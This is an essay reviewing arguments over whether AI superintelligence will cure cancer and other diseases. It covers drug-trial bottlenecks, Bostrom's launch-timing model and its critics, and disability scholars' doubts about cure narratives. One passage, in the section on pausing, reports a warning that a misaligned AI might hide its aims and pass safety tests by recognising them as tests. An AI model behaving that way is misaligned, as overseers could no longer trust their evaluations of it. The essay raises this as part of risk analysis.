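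Trial length also affects which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA relied on quick surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. Teslo expects AI to push investment further towards diseases with quick endpoints, and ageing research to fall behind unless somebody finds a faster way to measure ageing.

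There is also a circular problem, because AI needs data from human trials to predict which drugs will work in people. Teslo therefore wants many more small, early trials, mainly to learn how a drug behaves in the body. In Australia, most of these trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, and people in the industry told her that they start about twice as fast there as in the United States.

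Javorsky puts part of the blame on the FDA, whose rules for proving that a drug works date from 1962 and were written for one drug with one average result. If a drug helps 30% of patients a great deal and does nothing for the rest, its average effect is 30% of its effect on the patients it helps. The size of a trial grows with the inverse square of the effect, so testing the drug on everyone would take about 11 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.3²) as testing it only on those it helps. The company may run a smaller trial, see it fail and give up. If AI could identify the 30% beforehand, the company could test the drug on them alone. This barrier is therefore partly a lack of knowledge that a better researcher might supply.

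### Cures that nobody sells or few can afford

Antibiotics are the clearest case where discovery may not be the main difficulty. Asimov Press's *Antibiotics Are an Economic Failure* quotes César de la Fuente, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who calls the problem of discovering new antibiotics "essentially solved" thanks to AI. Patients take an antibiotic for a short time, and doctors keep the newest in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant. A company that develops one may therefore never earn back the cost of its trials.

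Javorsky's example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI in 2020 and that patients still can't get. She blames the market rather than the science. It is hard to know whether she is right, because the 2020 tests were in bacteria and mice, and by her own figure most treatments that cure mice fail in people.

Companies can abandon other drugs for commercial reasons too. Marcus's *F Cancer* repeats Javorsky's account of tanespimycin, a cancer drug that looked unprofitable to invest in further because it was difficult to make and had little time left on its patent. Javorsky also argues that a company can earn more from treating a patient for life than from curing them once, which is why some gene therapies cost over $1 million. But the antivirals that cure hepatitis C sold extremely well, so this incentive isn't always decisive.

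A cure may then be too expensive for the people who need it. The cancer treatment CAR-T costs more than $400,000, Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology, because technicians make each dose from one patient's own cells. Discrimination can also block access. McCarty describes a rice that survives two weeks of flooding and could save the harvests of poor farmers in South Asia. When it first came out, many farmers could not get the seed because others would not trade with people of their caste.

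AI could reduce some of these costs, and Javorsky wants it to, but she objects to the assumption that making a discovery is enough to get it to patients. Her objection matters more for the promise that most people would soon receive cures than for the claim that superintelligence could discover them.

### Better experiments and new instruments

McCarty agrees that slow experiments and poor measurements hold biology back, but he is more hopeful and describes how researchers could improve both. To copy a piece of DNA, for example, they often insert it in *E. coli* and wait for the bacteria to multiply, and the whole procedure can take a week. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes at best, while *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, divides every 9.4 minutes. Switching to it could save a day or two each time. Cheaper DNA would also help. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about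 $20 in 2000 to $0.10, but it has not fallen since 2020.

Measuring a cell usually kills it, but new techniques could change that. With one called Live-seq, scientists draw a tiny amount of fluid from a living cell and read the RNA in it, the molecules that show which genes are active. They can then return to the same cell later. A group at the California Institute of Technology has engineered cells to release packages of some of their RNA, so researchers can follow changes without opening the cell. These methods show that the limit isn't permanent, but they capture only part of what happens in a cell, and using them in a patient's tumour would be much harder than in a dish.

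McCarty says that scientists could make these advances without AI, but would probably make them faster with it. His essay doesn't discuss clinical trials, where a comparable advance would be a good surrogate endpoint. Teslo supports such endpoints, though she warns that a lack of technical skill may not be the obstacle. For example, researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as a substitute for counting fractures. The data were scattered among companies, few funders would pay for something that every competitor could use, and the regulator's process was slow and unclear.

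Some optimists go further and imagine an AI running trillions of experiments on small pieces of human tissue, or testing treatments in fish that develop cancer within weeks. These experiments could teach biologists a great deal about cells and tumours. But they would not show what a drug does to a person over 20 years unless the AI also learned to predict human outcomes reliably from the results. To learn that, it would have to compare many of the results with what happened in people.

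*Must AI cure cancer?*, from Faster, Please!, replies more modestly that AI could do a lot of good just by slowing the long rise in the cost of each new drug, through fewer errors and less wasted spending. The AI critic Gary Marcus agrees with most of Javorsky's essay but thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms. He argues that current systems reason poorly about chemistry and biology. If he is right, medicine does lack a certain kind of intelligence, as well as the other things on Javorsky's list.

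### The promise as a reason to race

Javorsky's most serious charge is that companies use the promise of a cure to justify "near-infinite risks and infinite investment". If superintelligence will cure cancer, anybody who wants to slow it down seems to be letting patients die. She sees the promise as naive optimism about medicine at best, and at worst as a way for companies to exploit people's hopes to raise money and protect themselves from criticism.

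She points out that such promises have failed before. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (2017) reports that Watson was not living up to expectations three years after IBM began selling it to hospitals. This suggests that companies sell medical AI before they know whether it works. It is weaker evidence about what superintelligence could do, because Watson was far less capable than today's systems.

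Javorsky also writes that private investors were on course to spend $540 billion in 2026 on building superintelligence, while the US National Cancer Institute had a 2025 budget of $7.2 billion, or 1.3% as much. The comparison is lopsided because it sets an entire industry against one public agency and leaves out what drug companies spend on cancer. Much of the computing power will also run ordinary commercial products, and investors might not put the money into medicine if they stopped building data centres. Still, biotechnology companies are struggling to raise funds, and Javorsky thinks some of the money that once went to them now goes to AI.

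None of this proves that executives disbelieve what they say, though Amodei's November video for investors fits the charge about fundraising. Javorsky also has a stake in the argument, because her institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

### What Javorsky would do with present AI

In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she says that society spends too much on computing power and too little on measuring biology. She is enthusiastic about AI that specialists build for one task, such as finding tumours early, predicting toxicity or matching patients to trials. She also aims for less than a cure in the strict sense, hoping that personalised treatments will let people live with cancer for a long time, often on maintenance treatment.

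Her plan begins with collecting more health data. Doctors mostly measure people who are already ill, so researchers don't know enough about how a healthy body varies. The UK Biobank has followed 500,000 volunteers for about 20 years, and she wants more projects like it. *The Roadmap Forward*, which accompanies her essay, also calls for a national cancer database and for electronic laboratory notebooks that preserve failed experiments so that AI can learn from them. Under other proposals, insurers would pay for lasting remission instead of for each dose, and a non-profit company would take promising but unprofitable drugs through trials.

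The roadmap describes finding better surrogate markers as the most valuable technical problem in medicine, because a reliable one could shorten a ten-year trial to a few years. Researchers would still have to follow at least one group of patients through the whole course of a disease to confirm that the marker predicted their outcomes. AI could find a promising marker next year, but confirming it for a slow disease might take another 20 years.

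Javorsky would also let the FDA approve drugs earlier on limited evidence, then require larger trials and withdraw the drugs that fail them. She admits this is risky. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has less than a one in five chance of including even one such case. The FDA already approves some drugs early on similar terms, but she says it has been weak at enforcing the follow-up trials.

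## Whether the hope of cures justifies building superintelligence soon

Javorsky would let patients take more risk with new drugs, because people also die while they wait for proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that people alive today could expect to live longer if somebody built it fairly soon, even if it might kill everyone. This surprised many of his readers, since he is best known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which he still thinks is possible.

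### Humanity as a heart patient

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient within the hour. Without it, the patient is unlikely to die on any given day but will eventually die. The right choice depends on how dangerous the operation is, how many years it would add, and whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

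The answer also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. On an impersonal view, people who might be born later count too, so extinction would be far worse than the deaths of eight billion people. He leaves that view for future work.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation gives everyone the same yearly risk of dying as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, for as long as they live. They would then live another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or around 1,400, years on average. (Whether medicine could ever do this is a separate question.) If the launch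 fails, everyone dies at once.

Let *x* be the chance of failure. Launching lengthens the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97%. Even a 3% chance of 1,400 years comes to 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people already have. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

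The 97% figure assumes everybody gets the treatment. If only one person in 100 got it and the rest kept their 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 53.6 years and the limit would drop to 25%. The figure also assumes nothing worse than death can happen. Readers in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everybody else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years so miserable that each one cancelled out a good year, the limit would be about 49%.

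Another reader noticed that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He had shown only that building superintelligence raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, in a model that ignores fairness and much else. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that he had picked the 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily".

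### How long to wait

Launching superintelligence later, after more safety research, would be less dangerous, but some people would die before the launch. Bostrom uses his second model to look for the best compromise.

Let *m*₀ be the mortality hazard before the launch, 1/40 (0.025) a year, and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year. Let *p* be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. If researchers remove 20% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.223, because e<sup>−0.223</sup> is 0.8.

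Now consider a short postponement, with its costs and benefits expressed as yearly rates. The cost is that a person may die before the launch. That happens at the rate *m*₀, and it takes away a chance of 1 − *p* of living another 1/*m*₁ years. The benefit has two parts. The person lives through the waiting time, which counts as one year per year, and the risk falls at the rate *rp*, where avoiding a failure is again worth 1/*m*₁ years. The best moment to launch comes when cost and benefit are equal:

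*m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ = 1 + *rp*/*m*₁

Multiplying both sides by *m*₁ and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₀).

With the numbers above, that is 0.0243 ÷ 0.248, or about 9.8%. If the risk is already lower than this, people should launch at once. A risk that starts at 20% takes 3.2 years to fall to 9.8%, and one that starts at 50% takes 7.3 years.

The formula in Bostrom's first appendix is the same condition, solved for the waiting time *t* from a starting risk *p*₀:

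*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

His table of best delays has no row for 20% progress a year, but the formula reproduces the rows for 10% and 50%. With 10% progress, the best delay is 8.1 months if the starting risk is 20% and 9.4 years if it is 50%. With 50% progress, the delays for those same risks are 2.6 years and 3.9 years. The table's entry for a 95% risk and 1% progress is wrong. It lists 14.3 years, which is the correct answer for an 80% risk, but the formula gives 31.4 years. A reader who programmed the model found the same mistake.

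If the starting risk is 20%, the best wait is longer when progress is 20% than when it is 10% or 50%, because waiting achieves little when progress is slow and the danger soon passes when it is fast.

When *r* is zero, the formula reduces to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/*m*₀, which gives the 97% limit. So even in this model, a risk that high is worth taking only if waiting can't make the launch any safer. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, people should wait until the risk is below 19%, and if research removes half each year, until it is 3.4%.

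Waiting can greatly increase the average length of life in the model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, launching immediately gives people an average of 700 years of life. Launching at the best time gives them about 1,060, even though 17% of them die before the launch.

### What changes the answer

That 17% is too high, because the model greatly overstates how many people die in the near future. It converts an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, although most deaths come late in life. At that rate, about 205 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population.

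The correction matters because the formula uses only the death rate around the time of launch. With a death rate of 0.76% instead of 2.5%, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 3%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes 8.5 years instead of 3.2. The true wait would be slightly shorter, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

The size of the benefit matters too. The table below keeps safety progress at 20% a year and changes one assumption at a time.

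| Assumption | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic numbers | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 8.7% | 3.7 years | 7.8 years |
| Success gives 60 years, not 1,400 | 3.4% | 8.0 years | 12.1 years |
| Current death rate of 0.76% | 3.0% | 8.5 years | 12.7 years |

The second row shows the effect of discounting, which means caring less about years that are further away. Discounting changes little here but has a large effect when safety progress is slow. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 expected years are worth only 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 are worth 18. The limit in the now-or-never choice therefore falls from 97% to 44%. In Bostrom's tables, with a 50% risk and 1% progress a year, discounting changes the best policy from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

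Discounting can also favor an earlier launch. If life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person wants that life sooner. If it would be twice as good, the 44% limit rises to 72%. Further improvements in quality of life make less and less difference, because people then care mainly about surviving to see the launch succeed.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, since few people would bet all their remaining years on a coin toss to double them. He assumes that the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.74, a figure from health economics. On this scale, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. In one of his cases, with a 50% risk and 10% progress a year, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

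This still assumes a high tolerance for risk. If we apply the same curve to plain years of life, a person would accept a 40% chance of dying today in return for doubling their remaining years. Most people would probably refuse. The estimates come from research on ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence of how people would value 1,400 years. More cautious preferences would justify waiting longer.

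Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers and is more interested in the general pattern. Part of that pattern holds up, because none of these changes leads to a delay of many decades if research reduces the risk by 20% a year. But the best delay can easily grow from a few years to a decade or more, which is a large difference for anyone deciding how fast to build superintelligence.

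### Hurry first, pause later

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before releasing it widely, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favors pausing at that point because safety researchers can learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors. They could test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their own work.

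He turns this into an assumed schedule. Researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, then by 25% over the following year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The first two stages would reduce a 20% risk to about 10.5%.

Many of the best pauses he calculates last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which he assumes safety progress slows. The advice to pause briefly therefore follows largely from his guess that most of the safety gains come early.

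That guess might be wrong, because a dangerous system could behave well during tests if it recognises them as tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or abilities. He says a growing body of evidence suggests that present systems are beginning to show the awareness this would require.

If developers can also make the system arrive sooner, doing so is usually the best choice in the model. Suppose it would normally arrive in five years with a starting risk of 20%. If safety progress is slow before it arrives, the best plan is to bring its arrival forward by the full five years, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

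Bostrom then adds safety tests to the model. The developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and the chance that it fails a test equals its actual risk. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. Several failures in a row are much more informative. In one scenario, testing reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% but doubles the average wait from 1.5 years to three. In another, good results bring the launch forward by two years on average. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

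Developers must also be able to pause. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. He notes that any lead is currently only a few months, which is too short for a pause of 1.3 years. Hurrying could make such a pause harder if it leaves several rivals almost level. The mathematical model doesn't include rivals.

Governments could enforce a longer pause, but Bostrom lists many ways it might go wrong. Work could move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends. A temporary ban could become permanent, or require a totalitarian system to enforce it. One reader objected that most of these describe a failed pause and are not reasons to avoid a successful one. That is fair, but someone who campaigns for a pause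 can't be sure it will succeed. Bostrom himself says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date depends on a person's chance of dying soon. Suppose the risk from launching keeps falling by 20% a year. Under the formula, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should favor launching once that risk is below 31%, so a 20% risk is worth taking today. Someone with a 0.2% chance of dying this year should wait until the risk falls from 20% to below 1%, which would take more than a decade.

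People who are old, ill, poor or miserable therefore have more reason to want an early launch. Bostrom points out that prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should favour an earlier date for that reason. He argues that poor people have fewer years left on average, even though populations in poor countries are younger.

It is unclear how age should affect who counts as badly off. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 of the same genetic disease, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely because they have lived for fewer years. But if about 70 years is enough for anyone, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch of superintelligence, and the best launch date is later. Bostrom rejects that view of a full life, and whether a very long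 life is desirable is a separate dispute. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### A rushed cure might kill the patient

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, agree that superintelligence could be wonderful and would consider it a tragedy if humanity never created it. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring AI about as quickly as possible before he concluded that it would not be aligned automatically. He and Soares now want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, which they proposed in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

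They grant that if a rushed launch could save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. But they expect a rushed launch to fail, and then "superintelligence kills exactly the same people" it was supposed to rescue. A cancer patient who would die during a long delay would also die in a failed launch, along with her children and her doctors. By waiting, she loses only the chance that the launch would have succeeded, which they consider tiny. They compare rushing to jumping off a cliff to escape altitude sickness when you could look for a path down.

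They also argue that the choice is between a reckless attempt now and a careful one later, not between gambling now and never having the benefits. Bostrom's timing models allow for this choice too, although his simplest one does not.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, Bostrom's tables support a long delay. With a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years, or 97 years with a 3% discount rate. If the risk never falls, the best choice is never to launch. But if it halves each year, starting from the same 99%, the best wait is only 4.9 years. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how dangerous superintelligence would be and how quickly research could make it safer. Nobody has measured either, and Bostrom gives results for a range of values without saying which he believes.

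Their argument is also weaker when the risk is moderate. If a launch had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the cancer patient would have a 90% chance of surviving it, and medicine might then save her. She might reasonably think that delay would reduce her chance of being cured.

### Surviving the wait

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend other ways to improve the chances of people who are dying now. Researchers can keep developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines. They can also use narrow AI, which handles specific tasks and resembles the specialised medical tools that Javorsky favours. Patients can arrange to have their brains preserved after death, in the hope that future doctors can revive and heal them.

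Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to make people immortal could almost certainly restore someone from a properly preserved brain. They conclude that brain preservation offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence, without endangering anyone else. They also recommend it to people who would risk everyone's life for their own immortality, whom they accuse of "mustache-twirling villainy".

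Brain preservation is a hope rather than a treatment, because nobody has revived a preserved human brain. Revival would depend on whether the tissue still holds what made the person who they were, since no AI could recover lost information. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods are good enough and have been for decades. He sees the main obstacles as social. Very few people sign up, and the prospect of waking up long after their own life has stopped puts many off.

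If preservation did work, it would weaken the case for hurrying. If doctors could eventually revive half of the people who died during the wait, then on Bostrom's original numbers it would be best to launch when the risk had fallen to about 5%, rather than 9.8%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait would be about six years rather than 3.2.

Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this could justify a much longer delay. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Even before that happens, it might make sense to set the launch 50 years away, because five years at today's death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it would bring about as many deaths as 9.5 years do now.

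One reader objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He models safety progress in great detail but treats the event that could most change his conclusions as a side case. His main tables therefore give the best delays for a world in which ordinary medicine makes no great advance against ageing.

Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to change global death rates. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he takes as another reason to pause as late as possible. He gave no estimate of the odds. Slow trials and missing data would hold back treatments for ageing with or without superintelligence, so the critics cannot count on a breakthrough soon. But a decade of extra research has some value, which the main tables leave out.

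### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's model treats extinction as no worse than the early deaths of everyone alive, and most of his critics think this is its biggest flaw. Häggström finds the choice especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives.

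People don't have to go nearly that far to reach a different answer. One reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date then moves from eight months away to 11 years away. These people could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk of extinction at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

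Another critic suggested that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they might have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and nobody would be alive today.

One defender of the person-affecting view argued that if each of the 10<sup>23</sup> or more people who might live in the future had significant weight, the eight billion people alive now would count for almost nothing by comparison. He also pointed out that people spend most of their money and effort on themselves and their living relatives, and that birth rates are falling.

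Bostrom replied to his critics that he was not claiming the person-affecting view is correct, but that he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, like a caucus in a parliament, and is therefore worth working out separately. He said governments already come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist. The calculation with a 10% sacrifice supports them, because even modest concern for the future adds a decade to the best delay.

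Häggström suspects that Bostrom's disclaimer works as "a kind of deniability clause", because readers will remember that a leading thinker on AI risk recommended speed, while Bostrom can always say he was only exploring one point of view. This complaint has limited support, since the paper states its assumption near the start and again at the opening of its conclusions. But the sentence in the conclusions that calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" doesn't repeat the assumption, so it is easy to quote out of context. Bostrom conceded that people may well quote his work misleadingly. The introduction to the online version warns that other factors are important too, and that the analysis of extinction risk "might never get done".

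### Who has agreed to the operation

Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000, and would think it absurd to be asked. This is his guess, not a survey result. But people do want things that a sum of healthy years leaves out, such as for their children to grow up or for humanity to continue.

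Bostrom suggests that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers, and he expects such wishes to roughly cancel out. Nothing similar offsets concern for people who are not yet born, which he leaves out along with the rest of the impersonal view.

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient chooses to risk only their own life, while those who launched superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of children and people who had refused. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He would instead require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he calls Bostrom's silence on the matter "shockingly elitist".

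When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as an analysis of an operation can help the patient decide. He also expects the real decision won't come from an ideal or fully legitimate process, so he thinks it useful to ask how people might influence it. His reply answers the charge that he wants experts to decide for everyone, but it doesn't explain how a company or government could be entitled to take the risk.

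Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave her own answer in an Atlantic essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. At 20, she learned that she carried a mutation that gave her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Around that time she met Amodei, who was then working in a laboratory that developed tests to detect cancer early. He became her mentor, helped her prepare for the scholarship that paid for her doctorate, and warned her about cancer-screening companies that exaggerated their claims.

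Pierson expects AI to help cancer research, but not to cure cancer soon enough to justify the wider dangers of rushing AI development, according to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026). Like the sceptics of fast cures, she cites clinical trials and limited biological data as obstacles. She adds that ethics rightly restricts experiments on people, whereas an AI learning chess or programming can try almost anything.

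In Bostrom's model, a delay in treatments alone would hardly change the best launch date. If they arrived ten years after a successful launch, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to 9.7% instead of 9.8%, because postponing the launch would also postpone the treatments. Pierson's argument is stronger if superintelligence would add only a few decades of life, or if ordinary research would find the same cures nearly as soon. She speaks only for herself, and a patient with months to live might choose differently. But she would still rather wait, even though she has more to gain from a quick cure than most people do.

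## The case that disability and death are not simply faults to be repaired

Bostrom and Pierson disagree about how much risk to accept for a cure, but both assume that people would want one. Some disability scholars doubt that every disabled person hopes to become non-disabled. Some philosophers doubt that a life without a natural end would be good for the person living it or for others.

### Impairments and barriers

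Disability scholars distinguish an impairment, which is a loss or difference in how a body or mind works, from the barriers that other people add. A spinal injury stops a wheelchair user from climbing stairs, but she can't get into the building because its owner never installed a lift. Ashley Shew, an amputee who teaches at Virginia Tech, describes two models of disability in an excerpt from her book *Against Technoableism* (Public Seminar, 2023). In the medical model, disability is a fault in the person, and experts should find the treatment or device that removes it. In the social model, the problem is stigma and a world built for other kinds of bodies.

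Impairment and disability don't always coincide. Shew points out that few people think of someone who wears glasses as disabled, although that person's eyesight is impaired. Some people with dwarfism are healthy, but shelves and bank counters are too high for them.

In another excerpt, *Ask Disabled People What They Want. It's Not Always Technology*, Shew describes a day with Jill, a friend from graduate school who used a wheelchair. It was the day of a football game, and a driver had parked in the marked space beside Jill's van, where its wheelchair lift folded out. Her apartment complex told her to call the police, and the police told her to call the apartment complex. She missed the event she had promised to help with. Either curing her paralysis or towing the car would have solved the problem that day.

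Shew accepts that disabled people's problems include pain and dysfunction, which ramps can't relieve. But she objects to the assumption that the impairment is always the thing to fix.

### Technology as rescue

In *Addressing Technoableism*, Shew uses "technoableism" to mean the belief that technology should eliminate disability and that doing so is obviously good. She isn't against devices, and uses a prosthetic leg herself. But she complains that engineers design prosthetic hands without talking to anyone who has lost a hand, and that journalists prefer exoskeletons to wheelchairs. An exoskeleton that climbs stairs lets everyone else leave the stairs as they are. Stories about such devices also tend to leave out who pays for and repairs them. Shew quotes the blogger Bill Peace, who wrote that misleading news stories convince people that "all paralyzed people share one goal in life — walking".

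She adds that technology companies use disability to make investing in them seem like a moral duty. Javorsky makes a similar argument about the use of cancer to promote superintelligence, and Musk's promises about walking also fit the pattern.

A further worry is that promised cures take money and attention away from access and care. The effect on money is hard to establish, because people who invest in brain implants would probably not otherwise pay for lifts, and building owners usually pay for ramps. The risk to attention is easier to see. A city council that believes paralysis will be curable in ten years has an excuse not to install a lift that would last for 30. If the cure is late, or works only for some injuries, people who needed the lift will have gone those years without access to the building.

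### What people with spinal cord injuries want back

Surveys of people with spinal cord injuries partly support Peace's complaint. In the researcher Kim Anderson's survey of 681 people, published in 2004, those with tetraplegia, which affects the arms as well as the legs, most wanted to recover the use of their arms and hands. Those with paraplegia, which spares the arms, put sexual function first. Both groups also wanted better bladder and bowel control. *Survey of the needs of patients with spinal cord injury* (2004) also found that people with tetraplegia gave high priority to improving hand function.

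In *Gaps in recovery priorities between individuals with spinal cord injury and healthcare professionals*, Samejima, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) asked 103 people in Japan to rank their priorities. The 55 with tetraplegia most often chose arm and hand function, and the 48 with paraplegia most often chose bladder function. Standing and walking ranked high in both groups. Sexual function ranked only sixth among people with paraplegia and 11th among those with tetraplegia, perhaps because Japanese couples are reluctant to discuss it.

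Priorities also differ between countries. Samejima and colleagues cite surveys in which people with paraplegia ranked walking first in India, and relief from pain and muscle spasms first in Korea. In *Functional recovery priorities and community rehabilitation service preferences of spinal cord injury*, a survey of people of Chinese background, those with paraplegia gave bladder and bowel function a median rank of 2 and walking a median rank of 3. Those with tetraplegia ranked use of their hands first, and walking below both upper-body strength and bladder and bowel function.

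The demands of daily care help explain these priorities. Samejima and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of people with spinal cord injuries spent more than half an hour on each session of bowel care. Fear of leaks keeps some people at home even when the buildings they might visit have ramps.

The Japanese survey was small, recruited people online and had to discard more than half of the responses. Participants had lived with their injuries for an average of 23 years, so most had had a long time to get used to a wheelchair. Newly injured people might care more about walking, although Anderson found only slight differences by time since injury.

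Samejima and colleagues also asked 85 health professionals what they thought patients wanted. The professionals gave too much weight to blood pressure, mental health and hand function, and too little to the bladder, bowels and sexual function. They may have been picturing patients with tetraplegia, and many worked in hospitals, where sudden drops in blood pressure often interrupt rehabilitation. They did not overrate walking. *SCI Health Choices*, another survey, criticises much research for concentrating on the functions that able-bodied people consider essential, such as walking.

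A complete repair of the spinal cord would restore all of these functions, so the rankings matter most for partial treatments. Musk hopes to carry signals from the brain to the limbs. If that worked for hands, it would give most people with tetraplegia what they want first, but it would not restore bladder function. The surveys are also a problem for the view that disability is entirely a matter of barriers. People with paraplegia would benefit from better public toilets, but they rank a change in their own bodies near the top of their priorities.

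### Cochlear implants

The longest-running dispute over a treatment of this kind is about cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals and send them to the auditory nerve. Many people who grew up with a sign language write "Deaf" with a capital letter because they see themselves as a community with its own language rather than as people with a defect. Shew quotes the poet Jillian Weise, who writes that hearing people would take offence if anyone asked them to learn to sign, yet want deaf people to "abandon our culture and consider ourselves cured".

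An adult who loses her hearing at 50 can decide for herself whether to get a cochlear implant, and few people would object to her choice. The hard cases are children born deaf, most of whom have hearing parents who don't sign. An implant helps most with learning to speak if surgeons fit it in the first few years of life, so if the parents wait until the child can choose, the best time for the operation will have passed.

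Supporters of implants reply that a child can have one and still learn to sign, which leaves more possibilities open than either would alone. This is a good answer if the family and the school teach the child both spoken and signed language. If they rely on the implant alone and it works badly, the child may reach school age without a full command of any language.

### Whether the choice would stay free

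Many disabled people want treatment. In *Addressing Technoableism*, Shew herself describes an Australian woman with severe epilepsy who pleaded to keep a brain implant that warned her of seizures after the company behind it ran out of money. The surveys also show that people with spinal injuries have clear priorities about which functions they want back. But because respondents were ranking a list of functions, the surveys don't show how many would refuse a cure altogether.

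Offering a treatment doesn't have to insult the people who decline it. A blind man can want to see without thinking that other blind people's lives are worth less, much as he might learn French without looking down on those who don't speak it.

This reply is more convincing while a treatment is rare. Imagine a signing school for deaf children that costs £2 million a year to run, however many pupils it has. With 200 pupils, that is £10,000 each. If four in five families choose implants and ordinary schools instead, the cost rises to £50,000 for each of the remaining 40 pupils, and the council may close the school. If it closes, the remaining families can still refuse an implant, but they will have lost much of what made refusal a reasonable option.

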